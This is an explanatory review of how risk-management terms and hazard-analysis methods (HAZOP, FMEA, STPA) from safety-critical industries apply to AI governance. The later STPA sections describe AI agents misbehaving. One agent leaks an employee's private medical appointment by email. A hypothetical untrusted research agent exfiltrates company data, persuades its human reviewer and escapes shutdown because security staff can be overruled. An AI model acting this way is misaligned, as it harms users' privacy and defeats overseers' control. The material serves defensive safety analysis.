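# Common risk concepts across safety-critical industries and their use in AI governance

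## What the common risk terms mean and why industries share them

Risk management is the organised work of finding out what could go wrong in an activity, estimating how likely and how bad it would be, and deciding what to do about it. Nuclear operators, airlines, chemical companies, railways, hospitals and banks all use much the same terms for this work, such as hazard, likelihood, control, indicator and tolerance. Since 2023, companies that develop general-purpose AI (systems such as large language models, which can do many different tasks) have published safety policies that borrow from this vocabulary. Lawmakers have begun to write parts of it into AI regulation. The terms had at least partly settled meanings before AI developers adopted them.

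### From hazard to harm

The terms describe one causal chain. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm is injury to people or damage to property, the environment or society. A hazard can exist for decades without hurting anyone. An event is an occurrence through which a hazard may lead to harm. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs, and severity is how bad it would be. In safety work, risk is the combination of likelihood and severity.

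The remaining terms describe how people manage the chain. A control is a measure that reduces a risk; AI developers usually call it a safeguard or a mitigation. Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place, and risk tolerance is the level that a risk must not exceed. Some of these quantities are hard to observe directly, so organisations track indicators instead. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, and a key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well a control works.

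Most of these definitions follow *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for committees that draft safety standards. Guide 51's definition of harm covers only people, property and the environment. The definition here adds harm to society. Guide 51 does not define indicators. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines the two kinds of indicators for AI developers.

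Consider a tank of chlorine at a waterworks, an airliner, and a language model that can write working attack code.

| Term | Chlorine tank | Airliner | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Toxic gas under pressure | A heavy, fuelled aircraft at height and speed | The ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| Event | A hose bursts during unloading | Both engines stop in flight | A criminal group uses the model to break into a power company |
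| Harm | Lung injuries and deaths downwind | Deaths on board and on the ground | A blackout, and the injuries that follow from it |
| Likelihood | Bursts per year, and the chance that people are downwind | Failures per flight hour | The chance per year that a group tries, gets past the safeguards and succeeds |
| Severity | How many people breathe the gas, and how much of it | How many people die | How many homes and hospitals lose power, and for how long |
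| Control | Automatic shut-off valve | Engine inspections | Filter on incoming requests |
| Residual risk | A burst while the valve is stuck open | A flock of birds that stops both engines | A disguised request that the filter misses |
| Tolerance | The highest yearly chance of death a neighbour may face | Less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | At most a 10% chance per year of enabling damage to critical infrastructure |
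| Indicator | Share of valve tests failed | Engine shutdowns per flight hour | Score on hacking tests (risk); share of attack requests blocked (control) |

The US Federal Aviation Administration sets the numerical tolerance for airliners. Campos and colleagues offer the one for language models only as an example of how a limit might be worded, and no regulator has endorsed it.

The examples in the three columns have nothing physical in common. The terms describe the role something plays in causing or preventing harm, and one material can play several roles. Chlorine is the hazard in the first column, but the waterworks keeps it as a control against waterborne disease.

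In Guide 51, the probability of harm depends on whether anyone is exposed to the hazard, whether the event occurs, and whether people can still avoid or limit the harm. For the tank, that means people downwind, a burst hose, and time to get indoors. Under the guide's ranking of controls, designers should first make the product inherently safe, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. At the waterworks, the controls would be, in order, a smaller tank, a shut-off valve and a warning sign. A rough equivalent for the language model would be to leave dangerous material out of its training data, filter requests, and publish a usage policy.

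### Two definitions of risk

"Risk" itself has been the hardest term to define. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the newly formed Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define the word. The committee worked for four years and gave up. In its final report, it advised each author to choose a definition and explain it clearly.

Two definitions of risk now dominate the standards. One comes from ISO 31073, the companion vocabulary to ISO 31000, a general guideline for managing any organisation's risks. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is any deviation from the expected, good or bad. India has adopted this vocabulary word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). The other definition, from Guide 51, is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm".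 Finance and economics use the term in further senses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that an investor may mean uncertainty about returns, including unexpected gains.

The choice of definition changes which risks an organisation lists. Under the ISO 31000 definition, the risks for a developer about to release a model include a lawsuit, a rival's earlier launch and even unexpected success. Injury to a stranger counts insofar as it affects somebody's objectives, which may well include safety but are chosen by the organisation. Under the Guide 51 definition, the injury counts directly and the rival's launch is excluded.

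The permitted responses to risk also differ. ISO 31073 lists several ways to treat a risk, including sharing it through insurance, retaining it by informed decision, and increasing it to pursue an opportunity. None of these makes the waterworks' neighbours safer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but gives Guide 51 priority for the content, and it leaves out risk transfer and acceptance because neither reduces harm. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.) This choice seems right for safety work. It also matches the European Union's AI Act, which defines risk in almost the same words as Guide 51 (*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, 2026).

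### Three questions about risk

Neither definition specifies what form an answer to "what is the risk?" should take. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) split the question into three: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen.

One answer to all three is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets,

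R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N.

Invented figures for the chlorine tank show how it works. The scenarios are listed from least to most damaging, and each entry in the last column is the probability of that scenario plus the probabilities of all the scenarios below it.

| Scenario | Probability per year | People injured | Probability per year of at least this many injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve leak | 0.01 | 2 | 0.01101 |
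| Hose burst | 0.001 | 50 | 0.00101 |
| Tank rupture | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.00001 |

Plotting the last column against the number of injuries gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. They objected to the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence, and preferred to say probability *and* consequence. Multiplying the two here and adding the results gives 0.08 injuries a year. A workshop with an 8% yearly chance of one cut hand has the same figure, though the two risks call for different preparations.

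The shorthand is still used. Campos and colleagues recommend stating risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time, but their example is a limit on the yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. That limit is a point on a risk curve, which is a better way to state risk tolerance than the product.

Analysts are also unsure of the probabilities, so Kaplan and Garrick separated frequency from probability. They defined frequency as what one would count after running the plant for millions of years, and probability as a degree of confidence given the evidence. Since nobody has run the plant for that long, they replaced the single number pᵢ with a probability curve over the unknown frequency φᵢ, which makes the triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ). An analyst can then be, for example, 90% confident that accidents injuring 50 or more people happen no more than once in 300 years.

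Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US assessment of nuclear accidents, raised a harder objection. They argued that any list of scenarios is finite and that the dangerous ones are those nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the method had this limitation but denied that it counted against reactors in particular, because an analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete. They proposed adding a category for "other" scenarios and estimating its probability from the evidence, including the years of operation so far without such an event. This works better for a fleet of similar reactors, which builds up a long record, than for a language model released last month, which has almost no record and whose successor may behave differently.

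The same paper gives the usual illustration of the difference between hazard and risk. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it carries great risk in a rowboat and little in the liner Queen Elizabeth. Kaplan and Garrick wrote this symbolically as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, so adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero.

Their scheme has lasted. Paté-Cornell (2025) still describes quantitative risk by the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios, and cites them for it.

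### Why the words recur

Industries share these terms partly because anyone who explains how harm happens needs words for the same roles. The UK Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) lists them in its *Risk Lexicon* (2021): a trigger, a control that may stop the trigger from causing the bad event, the event itself, and something that may soften its consequences. These roles apply whether the product is a toaster or a toy. Kaplan reported using the triplets for engineering, investment, agricultural pests and the environment. He also applied them to the toxicologist's dose-response curve by treating "the animal stays healthy" as the scenario that goes to plan.

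Standards committees also wrote definitions for use across industries. ISO/IEC's *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002), known as Guide 73, offered generic definitions and referred readers to Guide 51 for safety. ISO (2009) revised it for use across "different applications and types". The article *ISO 31000:2009* reports that hundreds of risk professionals worked on that revision and the new ISO 31000 over four years and seven drafts, aiming to clear up inconsistent definitions. ISO 31073 replaced Guide 73 in 2022 and kept many of its entries.

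Guide 51 spread in a similar way because it is written for people who write other standards. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) shows that the medical-device standard ISO 14971 defines risk, hazard and harm in nearly identical terms. The IEC's vocabulary for electrical energy storage defines safety as freedom "from risk that is not tolerable", which is Guide 51's definition with "which" changed to "that". Some of the agreement between industries therefore comes from copying rather than independent discovery.

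Industries also came to share terms by sharing methods. Nuclear power and aviation both use probabilistic risk assessment, which traces chains of failures and assigns numbers to them. Kaplan and Garrick reproduce a table that applies this kind of analysis to railways, giving the probability that a given number of people receive a given radiation dose when a train carries spent nuclear fuel 1,000 miles. *Risk Management Practices in Information Security* (2020) lists fault trees among the techniques available to computer-security staff, along with hazard and operability studies, which chemical engineers devised for process plants. Several industries took terms from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems.

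Finally, every industry has to decide how much safety is enough. Guide 51 assumes that every product contains hazards and keeps some residual risk. It warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and it advises replacing the word with a more exact one where possible, such as "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The guide defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. An industry that accepts this definition needs terms for the risk that remains and for the level at which risk stops being acceptable.

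### What the vocabulary adds to reasoning

The standards agree on a sequence of work as well as on words. Raz and Hillson (2005), in *A Comparative Review of Risk Management Standards*, compared nine major standards by scope, steps and emphasis. Campos and colleagues report five common steps from that review:

1. Planning: set the context, the acceptable level of risk, and who is responsible.
2. Identification: find the risks and their sources.
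3. Analysis: estimate probabilities and consequences, and rank the risks.
4. Treatment: choose controls and apply them.
5. Control and monitoring: check whether the controls work and whether the risks have changed.

Campos and colleagues describe the steps as common to most industries, but the review compared documents, so it is much stronger evidence of what standards recommend than of what factories and hospitals do. Later sources divide the work slightly differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides it into identifying risk, analysing and evaluating it, mitigating it, and governing it, and notes that leading standards are often compatible even where their terms differ.

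A standard sequence of steps makes it easier to see what a company's safety policy lacks. Campos and colleagues drew on two 2024 reviews of AI companies' policies and listed what was missing: a well-defined risk tolerance, quantitative or even semi-quantitative estimates of risk, and a systematic search for risks. (SaferAI, where most of them worked, produced one of the two reviews.) The missing risk tolerance worried them most. Without a stated limit, risk can rise with each more capable model while controls fall further behind, and nobody can show that a limit has been crossed. Companies have since revised their policies, but the check still works because it requires only the list of steps and the policy.

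The vocabulary also separates estimating a risk from accepting it. In Guide 51, risk analysis identifies hazards and estimates the risk, and risk evaluation then determines whether the risk exceeds the tolerable level. An engineer who reports that a plant has a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a fatal leak has completed the analysis, but someone must still decide whether that risk is low enough for the plant to open. Guide 51 bases the tolerable level on "the current values of society", on which the engineer has no special authority.

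Kaplan and Garrick thought the idea of an acceptable level of risk was misleading. They argued that nobody accepts a risk in isolation, only as part of an option with costs and benefits. A small risk is unacceptable if a cheap fix would remove it, and a large one may be worth taking for a large enough benefit. Guide 51 partly addresses this objection by including cost-effectiveness among the factors that determine tolerable risk. However, an inspector can check compliance with a fixed limit without redoing the whole comparison of options, a practical advantage that their argument omits.

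The shared terms also make it easier to identify what people disagree about. Suppose three reviewers dispute whether a company may release the language model in the table. The first doubts that criminals would gain anything from it. The second thinks they would, but trusts the filter. The third accepts both colleagues' estimates but still objects. They are disagreeing about likelihood, control and tolerance, respectively. An experiment on how much the model helps attackers could change the first reviewer's mind, and a determined attempt to beat the filter could change the second's. No measurement will settle the third reviewer's objection, because it is about how much risk people should have to accept.

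Written assessments also let a reader dispute a hazard's severity rating without denying the hazard. For example, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) identifies a hazard in which a language model produces biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits particular groups. It rates the severity "critical" where incitement or discrimination may injure several people.

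### Where shared words mislead

Kaplan had two half-serious "theorems": half the world's problems come from people using the same words with different meanings, and the other half come from people using different words with the same meaning. Both problems occur in the vocabulary of risk.

The car industry's standard for electrical and electronic systems, ISO 26262, defines a hazard narrowly, as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and counts only harm to people, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) explains. This definition suited cars whose dangers came mostly from broken parts, but it fits badly when a camera works as designed and the software still mistakes a white lorry for the sky. The industry added a second standard, ISO 21448, for dangers that arise without a fault. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) points out that such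 definitions do not carry over directly to AI. A language model that writes correct attack code on request has not malfunctioned in the ISO 26262 sense, so a team that used the car definition unchanged could leave this hazard off its list.

"Risk evaluation" has at least three meanings. In ISO 31073 it is the comparison of an estimated risk with preset criteria. OPSS adds policy considerations such as public perception and political concern. In the proton-therapy report *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), it comes after mitigation and means checking whether the mitigation worked. "Tolerance" also varies in meaning. ISO 31073 defines it as an organisation's readiness to bear residual risk, while Campos and colleagues use it to mean a level of risk. For the related term "risk appetite", OPSS gives its own definition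 and lists thirteen variants from other bodies in a footnote.

The reverse problem, where different terms name much the same concept, is easier to fix. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses "risk source" where other standards use "hazard", and treats the two as essentially the same. ISO 31073 distinguishes them more carefully, treating a hazard as one possible kind of risk source. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that a "hazardous event" in Guide 51 plays much the same role as a "threat model" in research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. People who use one term may have missed similar work by people who use the other.

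ISO foresaw some of this and warned in the introduction to ISO 31073 that "risk management is application specific" and that the terms of a particular discipline may need to replace the standard's own. Kaplan similarly advises beginning every assessment with a very clear description of the scenario in which everything goes to plan. That description takes one line for a flight from Oslo to Rome, but it is hard even to begin for a system that people use to write poems, check contracts and repair software. Ziosi and colleagues also find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

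### Testing a borrowed term

We can test whether a term still works in a new field by asking whether its definition still applies, whether the method behind it still applies, whether there is data to use it with, and whether anyone has the authority to enforce it.

The aviation limit passes all four tests in its own industry. "Catastrophic" has a fixed meaning there (a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing), engineers have methods for calculating failure rates, airlines log their flight hours, and the regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft. The 10% example for language models takes the same form, but it is much less clear whether comparable methods, data and regulatory authority can be established for them. Writing in early 2025, Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that explicitly set its risk tolerance this way.

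Where a term fails the test, the reason matters, because different failures need different repairs. Ziosi and colleagues, writing in April 2026, set out to map the unsolved problems in managing the risks of frontier AI. They went through planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation in turn. For each stage they reviewed the literature, compared established standards with current AI practice, and named the people best placed to work on each open problem. They deliberately proposed no solutions. They sorted the problems into three types:

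- a lack of scientific or technical consensus, where nobody yet knows the right answer;
- a misfit with established risk management, where AI practice departs from the older frameworks or puts them under strain;
- poor implementation, where people agree on what to do and do not do it, or do it badly.

Of the ten problems listed under planning, five are misfits and five are failures of implementation. How to state acceptable risk in terms of harm is classed as a misfit because older industries set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger controls. Getting developers to take foreseeable misuse into account is classed as poor implementation because the standards already ask for it. None of the ten is caused by missing science, so more research on the models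 would not by itself settle any of them. The question of authority gets less attention in the scheme because Ziosi and colleagues left governance activities such as monitoring and reporting out of their review to keep it manageable.

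## Hazards, from chemical plants to AI systems

"Hazard" in its oldest sense means an inherent property of a substance or energy source, such as toxicity or high voltage, that can injure people if the substance or energy is released. Chlorine, for example, is poisonous even while it is contained. An inspector can find many of these hazards by walking round a site with a list of dangerous substances and energy sources. Ziosi and colleagues note that other risk sources, such as poor data or unclear authority over a decision, are not inherently harmful.

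The list is no help with software. Code does harm through whatever it controls, and it can do so while every part works.

### From a dangerous property to a dangerous state

In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. Its software kept the thrust reversers from deploying until it detected a landing, which it did by checking for 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft came down on one side first, and its wheels slid over the water. The reversers deployed nine seconds after touchdown, 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway, and the pilots could not override the software. The aircraft overran the runway, crashed and caught fire. In lecture slides on the crash, Thomas (2018) points out that the software operated exactly as its designers had specified. Airbus later lowered the weight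 threshold to 2 tons.

Accidents like this fall under system safety, the engineering discipline that manages hazards across a whole system, including its people and organisations. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the discipline, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. At Warsaw, the hazard was an aircraft on the ground that could not yet brake. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, from a death to a ruined reputation.

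*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains that this definition is appealing because it limits attention to states the system should never be in and leaves designers free to choose how to prevent them. For example, Airbus could change the threshold even though it had no control over whether the runway was wet.

The definition also applies the word "hazard" to a later point in the causal chain. In Guide 51's terms, the heavy, fast aircraft is the hazard and the failure to brake is an event. Chemical plants will therefore mostly list things as hazards, while system-safety teams will list situations.

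### HAZOP and FMEA

Chemical engineers look for hazards with the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team takes one section of a plant at a time and states what it should do. It then combines each physical quantity in that section with a fixed list of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "less", and asks what could cause each deviation, what would follow, and what protection exists. For the hose that fills the waterworks' chlorine tank, an invented study might begin like this:

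| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Blocked line | The crew disconnects a hose that is still full of gas | Pressure gauge at the coupling |
| More pressure | A driver opens the supply valve too far | The hose bursts | Relief valve |
| Less pressure | Cracked seal | A slow leak that nobody notices | Gas detector |

The guidewords are useful because the team applies them mechanically, and so has to consider deviations that nobody had thought to worry about. This partly addresses the old complaint that lists of scenarios omit the ones nobody imagined.

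In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the causes, effects and controls of each failure. The waterworks' shut-off valve might stick open, which matters when a hose bursts, or stick closed, which cuts off the disinfectant. Engineers were using FMEA on military technology as early as the 1940s, according to *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024). FMEA would have found little at Warsaw, because no part failed there.

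In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (March 2023; a later posting is dated 2026), Heidy Khlaaf, then writing for the security company Trail of Bits, doubts that FMEA suits AI at all. She argues that FMEA assumes hardware whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software fails because of its design. FMEA fits machine learning even less well, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

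HAZOP is hard to apply to the inside of a language model for the same reason. The method needs a statement of what each section should do, and nobody has written one for the model's internals. A team could still study the software around the model, asking for example what happens if an agent has "more" access than its task requires or if the system keeps "no" record of a request. Ziosi and colleagues report that such methods work less well when systems are complex and general-purpose. They also mention newer adaptations, such as aspect-oriented hazard analysis, which starts from a taxonomy of an AI system's knowledge and capabilities.

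### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. Leveson developed it with John Thomas, and their *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains how to use it on real projects. A controller is anything that issues commands, such as a pilot, a manager, a program or a regulator. It acts on a process, receives feedback from it, and contains a process model, which represents the state of that process. Leveson argues that accidents often happen when the process model does not match the process. In the Warsaw accident, the software still registered the aircraft as airborne after it had landed.

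An STPA has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the boundary of the system and the hazards that could lead to each loss. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the aircraft must be able to brake once it has landed".
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what commands each process and what feedback returns.
3. Take each command and ask how it could lead to a hazard. The controller might fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. A command (or a missing command) that leads to a hazard in one of these ways is an unsafe control action.
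4. Work out why the controller would behave like that, or why a correct command might have no effect. Analysts call these explanations loss scenarios and write safety requirements to prevent them.

The steps do not require a part to break or the controller to be a machine. Dobbe applies the scheme to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk-classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. In Dobbe's analysis, the process model should have included how a false accusation affects a family's finances and health. The designers could then have written constraints against unjustified accusations, including a proper way for families to contest them, a requirement that testing the algorithm's accuracy would not have produced.

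### A worked example: an agent with a calendar and an email account

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an AI agent, a language model that plans its own steps and uses software tools. The example agent resolves conflicts in an employee's calendar. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. The employee books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, at the same time as an existing meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the colleagues an email that reveals the reason.

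The loss is a breach of the employee's privacy, and the hazard is a state in which the agent sends information to someone who has no right to it. The agent is the controller, and the calendar and email account are what it controls. Doshi and colleagues go straight from losses to the behaviour that could cause them. Applying STPA's four questions to the command "email the attendees" gives a fuller list:

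| How the command becomes unsafe | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | The agent moves the meeting and tells nobody | Colleagues miss the meeting |
| The agent gives it when it is dangerous | The email mentions the medical appointment | The employee's privacy |
| Wrong time or order | The email goes out before the calendar accepts the change | Colleagues arrive at the wrong time |
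| Wrong duration | The agent stops after emailing half the attendees | Some colleagues miss the meeting |

In the loss scenario behind the leak, the listing tool returns every event with all its details. The model can therefore see the appointment's title when it writes the email, and nothing marks the title as private. No tool has failed, so an FMEA of the tools would not identify this scenario.

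Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements. First, notification emails must contain only the essential details of the event, with no private information unless the user authorises it. Second, the agent must promptly tell all other attendees about any change. Software cannot enforce these requirements as worded, so the researchers turn them into rules about data and tools. All details of an event must be kept private from people who are not attending it, and no email may contain data that must be kept private from its recipient. Every change to an event must lead directly to one email per attendee.

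These rules are stronger than a second AI model that reads outgoing mail for sensitive content. The second model would have to infer from an appointment's title that it is embarrassing, whereas the rule needs only the list of attendees. A program outside the agent checks each tool call before it runs and can block it, allow it, require another call, or ask the user.

The two requirements also limit each other. The team considers a cautious policy that forbids all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. This would stop the leak, but an agent that lists events to find clashes could then never notify anyone.

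The team tested the idea on a formal model of the agent, using a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. Under the rules, the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the participants. The guarantee depends on each tool correctly labeling which of its data is private, and the team had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules in a working agent. They deliberately chose a narrow agent because, they write, general-purpose agents have such a wide scope that precise safety requirements are difficult to state, which makes them hard to secure.

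### Trials on AI systems

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three very different kinds of AI:

- a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies;
- a Canadian system that learns by trial and reward to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas, with nobody approving each dose;
- text-to-image platforms that artists use to make storyboards.

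The lead author met the sepsis model's developers once and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin system, she met two researchers monthly for eight months, and for the image platforms, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. She then did all three analyses, checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and had her co-authors review the results.

All four steps worked, and the search for unsafe control actions needed the least change. Defining losses needed more, with the lists extended beyond death and injury to include the loss of patients' privacy, diabetics' comfort and autonomy, and artists' creativity. A system's role in the control structure also depended on how it was used. A sepsis model is an adviser in a hospital where doctors may ignore its alerts, but a controller in one that requires doctors to act on them. Rismani and colleagues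 also found a type of loss scenario that conventional STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining or wider use changes what a system can do faster than its safeguards adapt. They wrote up their adaptations as a guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), and piloted it with students on a graduate course.

The image platforms were the hardest to analyze. People can use them for almost anything, and a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. The team made the analysis workable by narrowing it to a single use, making and publishing one output such as a storyboard, where people control the prompt, the safety filter and the decision to publish. The study is good evidence that STPA's concepts can describe AI in a known setting. It does not show that STPA finds more than other methods, because nobody ran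 another method on the same systems. None of the three systems was the kind of agent that worries AI companies most.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyzes a hypothetical agent that does research inside an AI company, has access to valuable code, and may not be trustworthy. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this scenario, a structured argument that the arrangement is safe enough. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards. For one loss (the company's intellectual property) and one hazard (the agent sends sensitive data outside the company), he traced four unsafe control actions back to their causes.

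Several causes lay outside the model. Security staff might lack the authority to shut the agent down when research managers want a project finished. The system might not check whether a reset of the agent's memory had worked. The agent might be able to persuade the human who reviews its work. The earlier sketch was not meant to be complete, so its gaps are weak evidence that STPA is better than competing methods, and Mylius does not claim that it is. The causes themselves are the more useful result, because testing the model alone would not reveal that the security team can be overruled.

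STPA does not require failure rates, which Mylius considers an advantage in a field with sparse data. However, it does not produce likelihoods, so a company can use it to identify what to prevent but not to judge whether the residual risk is low enough.

Mylius also suggests that language models could do part of the work, since STPA divides it into small, traceable tasks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool built for this purpose. The paper lists hazards including an unlogged call to the model, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. It uses these to derive 29 principles for the tool, each enforced at a specific point in the code.

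### Who does the work

A method is of little use if nobody has the time or a reason to apply it. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight practitioners and instructors about hazard analysis for AI-based systems. They approached 37 people, mostly through personal connections, and suspected that concerns about legal liability kept some away. Two participants wanted to see the questions in advance.

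The interviewees said that formal hazard analysis happens mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, they said, teams often skip it because they find it too slow, and some organisations avoid looking for hazards because a written record could later make them culpable. One participant had tried a method of their own at a company, which liked the thinking it prompted but found it too complicated for the team's timetable. Another said that colleagues left a designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Eight interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, but they suggest that authority matters at least as much as technique.

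In 2025, Mylius found that AI companies' policies still lacked the systematic search for risks that Campos and colleagues had found missing. The policies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts instead. He expects companies to object that STPA is slow and expensive. In response, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot shows that STPA need not be expensive, but it is weaker evidence of what the method would find in frontier AI, because it concerned the reliability of online services, which engineers understand far better than they understand language models. Mylius recommends starting with a trial by one or two people on a single threat.

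### Safety without a fixed use

Khlaaf thinks AI researchers have borrowed terms from safety engineering without keeping the distinctions between them, using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. She defines hazard and risk much as Guide 51 does, and reserves "threat" for security, where it means an event that could compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Hazard analysis aims to protect a system's surroundings from the system. A team that does only threat modelling, which aims to protect the system from its surroundings, may miss harm to bystanders.

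More seriously, she argues that the field confuses safety with alignment. An aligned system does what its makers intend or, in engineering terms, meets a requirement. Safety concerns the harm a system may do even while meeting that requirement. For example, a self-driving car is required to move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply. A developer who treats the lane change as the safety measure overlooks the risk to other drivers.

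The distinction is sound, but alignment is still relevant to safety. Khlaaf accepts that harm can also come from failures to carry out the intent, and an agent pursuing some other aim is an example of such a failure. Training that makes this rarer reduces a risk, but it does not identify the harm that the intended behaviour could cause.

Khlaaf proposes making the hazards of a general-purpose model manageable by defining an operational design domain for each use. The term comes from automated driving, where it describes the conditions in which a vehicle can operate properly, such as motorways in clear weather. Her version for AI has five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through the combinations. One of her examples is a skin-cancer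 classifier that may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data under-represents some groups.

Khlaaf argues that an AI model that serves many fields should have a separate assessment for each intended use. She anticipates the objection that general-purpose systems have no fixed use, and answers it with a comparison to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design under particular requirements and have no procedure for "generic" vehicles.

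This works where someone chooses the use and can restrict the system to it. A carmaker can prevent its software from engaging off the motorway, and a company can give its calendar agent only three tools. The provider of a public chatbot has much less power to keep people within a domain, and criminals have no interest in staying within it. Standards already ask assessors to consider foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for anticipating it are still immature. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 fields of application and 19 protected characteristics, which make 323 pairs before an assessor considers the other three headings.

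In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) draws a harsher conclusion in response to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which defined the safety of an AI system largely by whether it avoids harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that this definition describes reliability, which a model can have by itself, whereas safety is a property of the whole system of models, people and procedures. For example, very accurate facial recognition can be dangerous if it is used to persecute a minority. An unreliable weather forecast need not endanger a flight, because pilots receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

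Dobbe sees general-purpose AI as the extreme case of what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Physical materials limit what a machine's designer can attempt, but software has no such limits, so it grows until nobody understands what it should or should not do. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that many safety-critical settings should use simpler systems instead.

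The reply about open-ended use does not refute his central claim, that nobody can show a model to be safe in isolation, and even strengthens it. The model that leaks a medical appointment with one set of tools cannot do so with another, so a developer who does not know which tools the model will have cannot vouch for its safety. But safety work need not wait until the setting is known. One model may end up in thousands of products, and a correction to the model reaches all of them. If people can download the model, the developer may be able to count only on the changes it makes before release.

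Leveson's definition of a hazard assumes the worst conditions outside the system, which also makes open-ended use less of an obstacle. An analyst studying a model that writes attack code can assume that its users include a competent criminal, without listing everyone else. This suits severe harms that one determined person can cause. It helps much less with bad medical advice, where the harm depends on who is asking and whether a doctor will check the answer.

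### Work that safety engineering may leave out

A different objection is that safety engineering is too narrow a home for AI safety. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They contrast this with an "engineering conception", on which work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering. That conception, they argue, would exclude several established lines of work:

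- theoretical arguments, such as the claim that capable agents with very different goals would all tend to gather resources;
- philosophical work on what alignment should mean;
- proposals for governance, such as licences for models trained with large amounts of computing power.

They care about the boundary because it affects who gets funding and whom policymakers consult.

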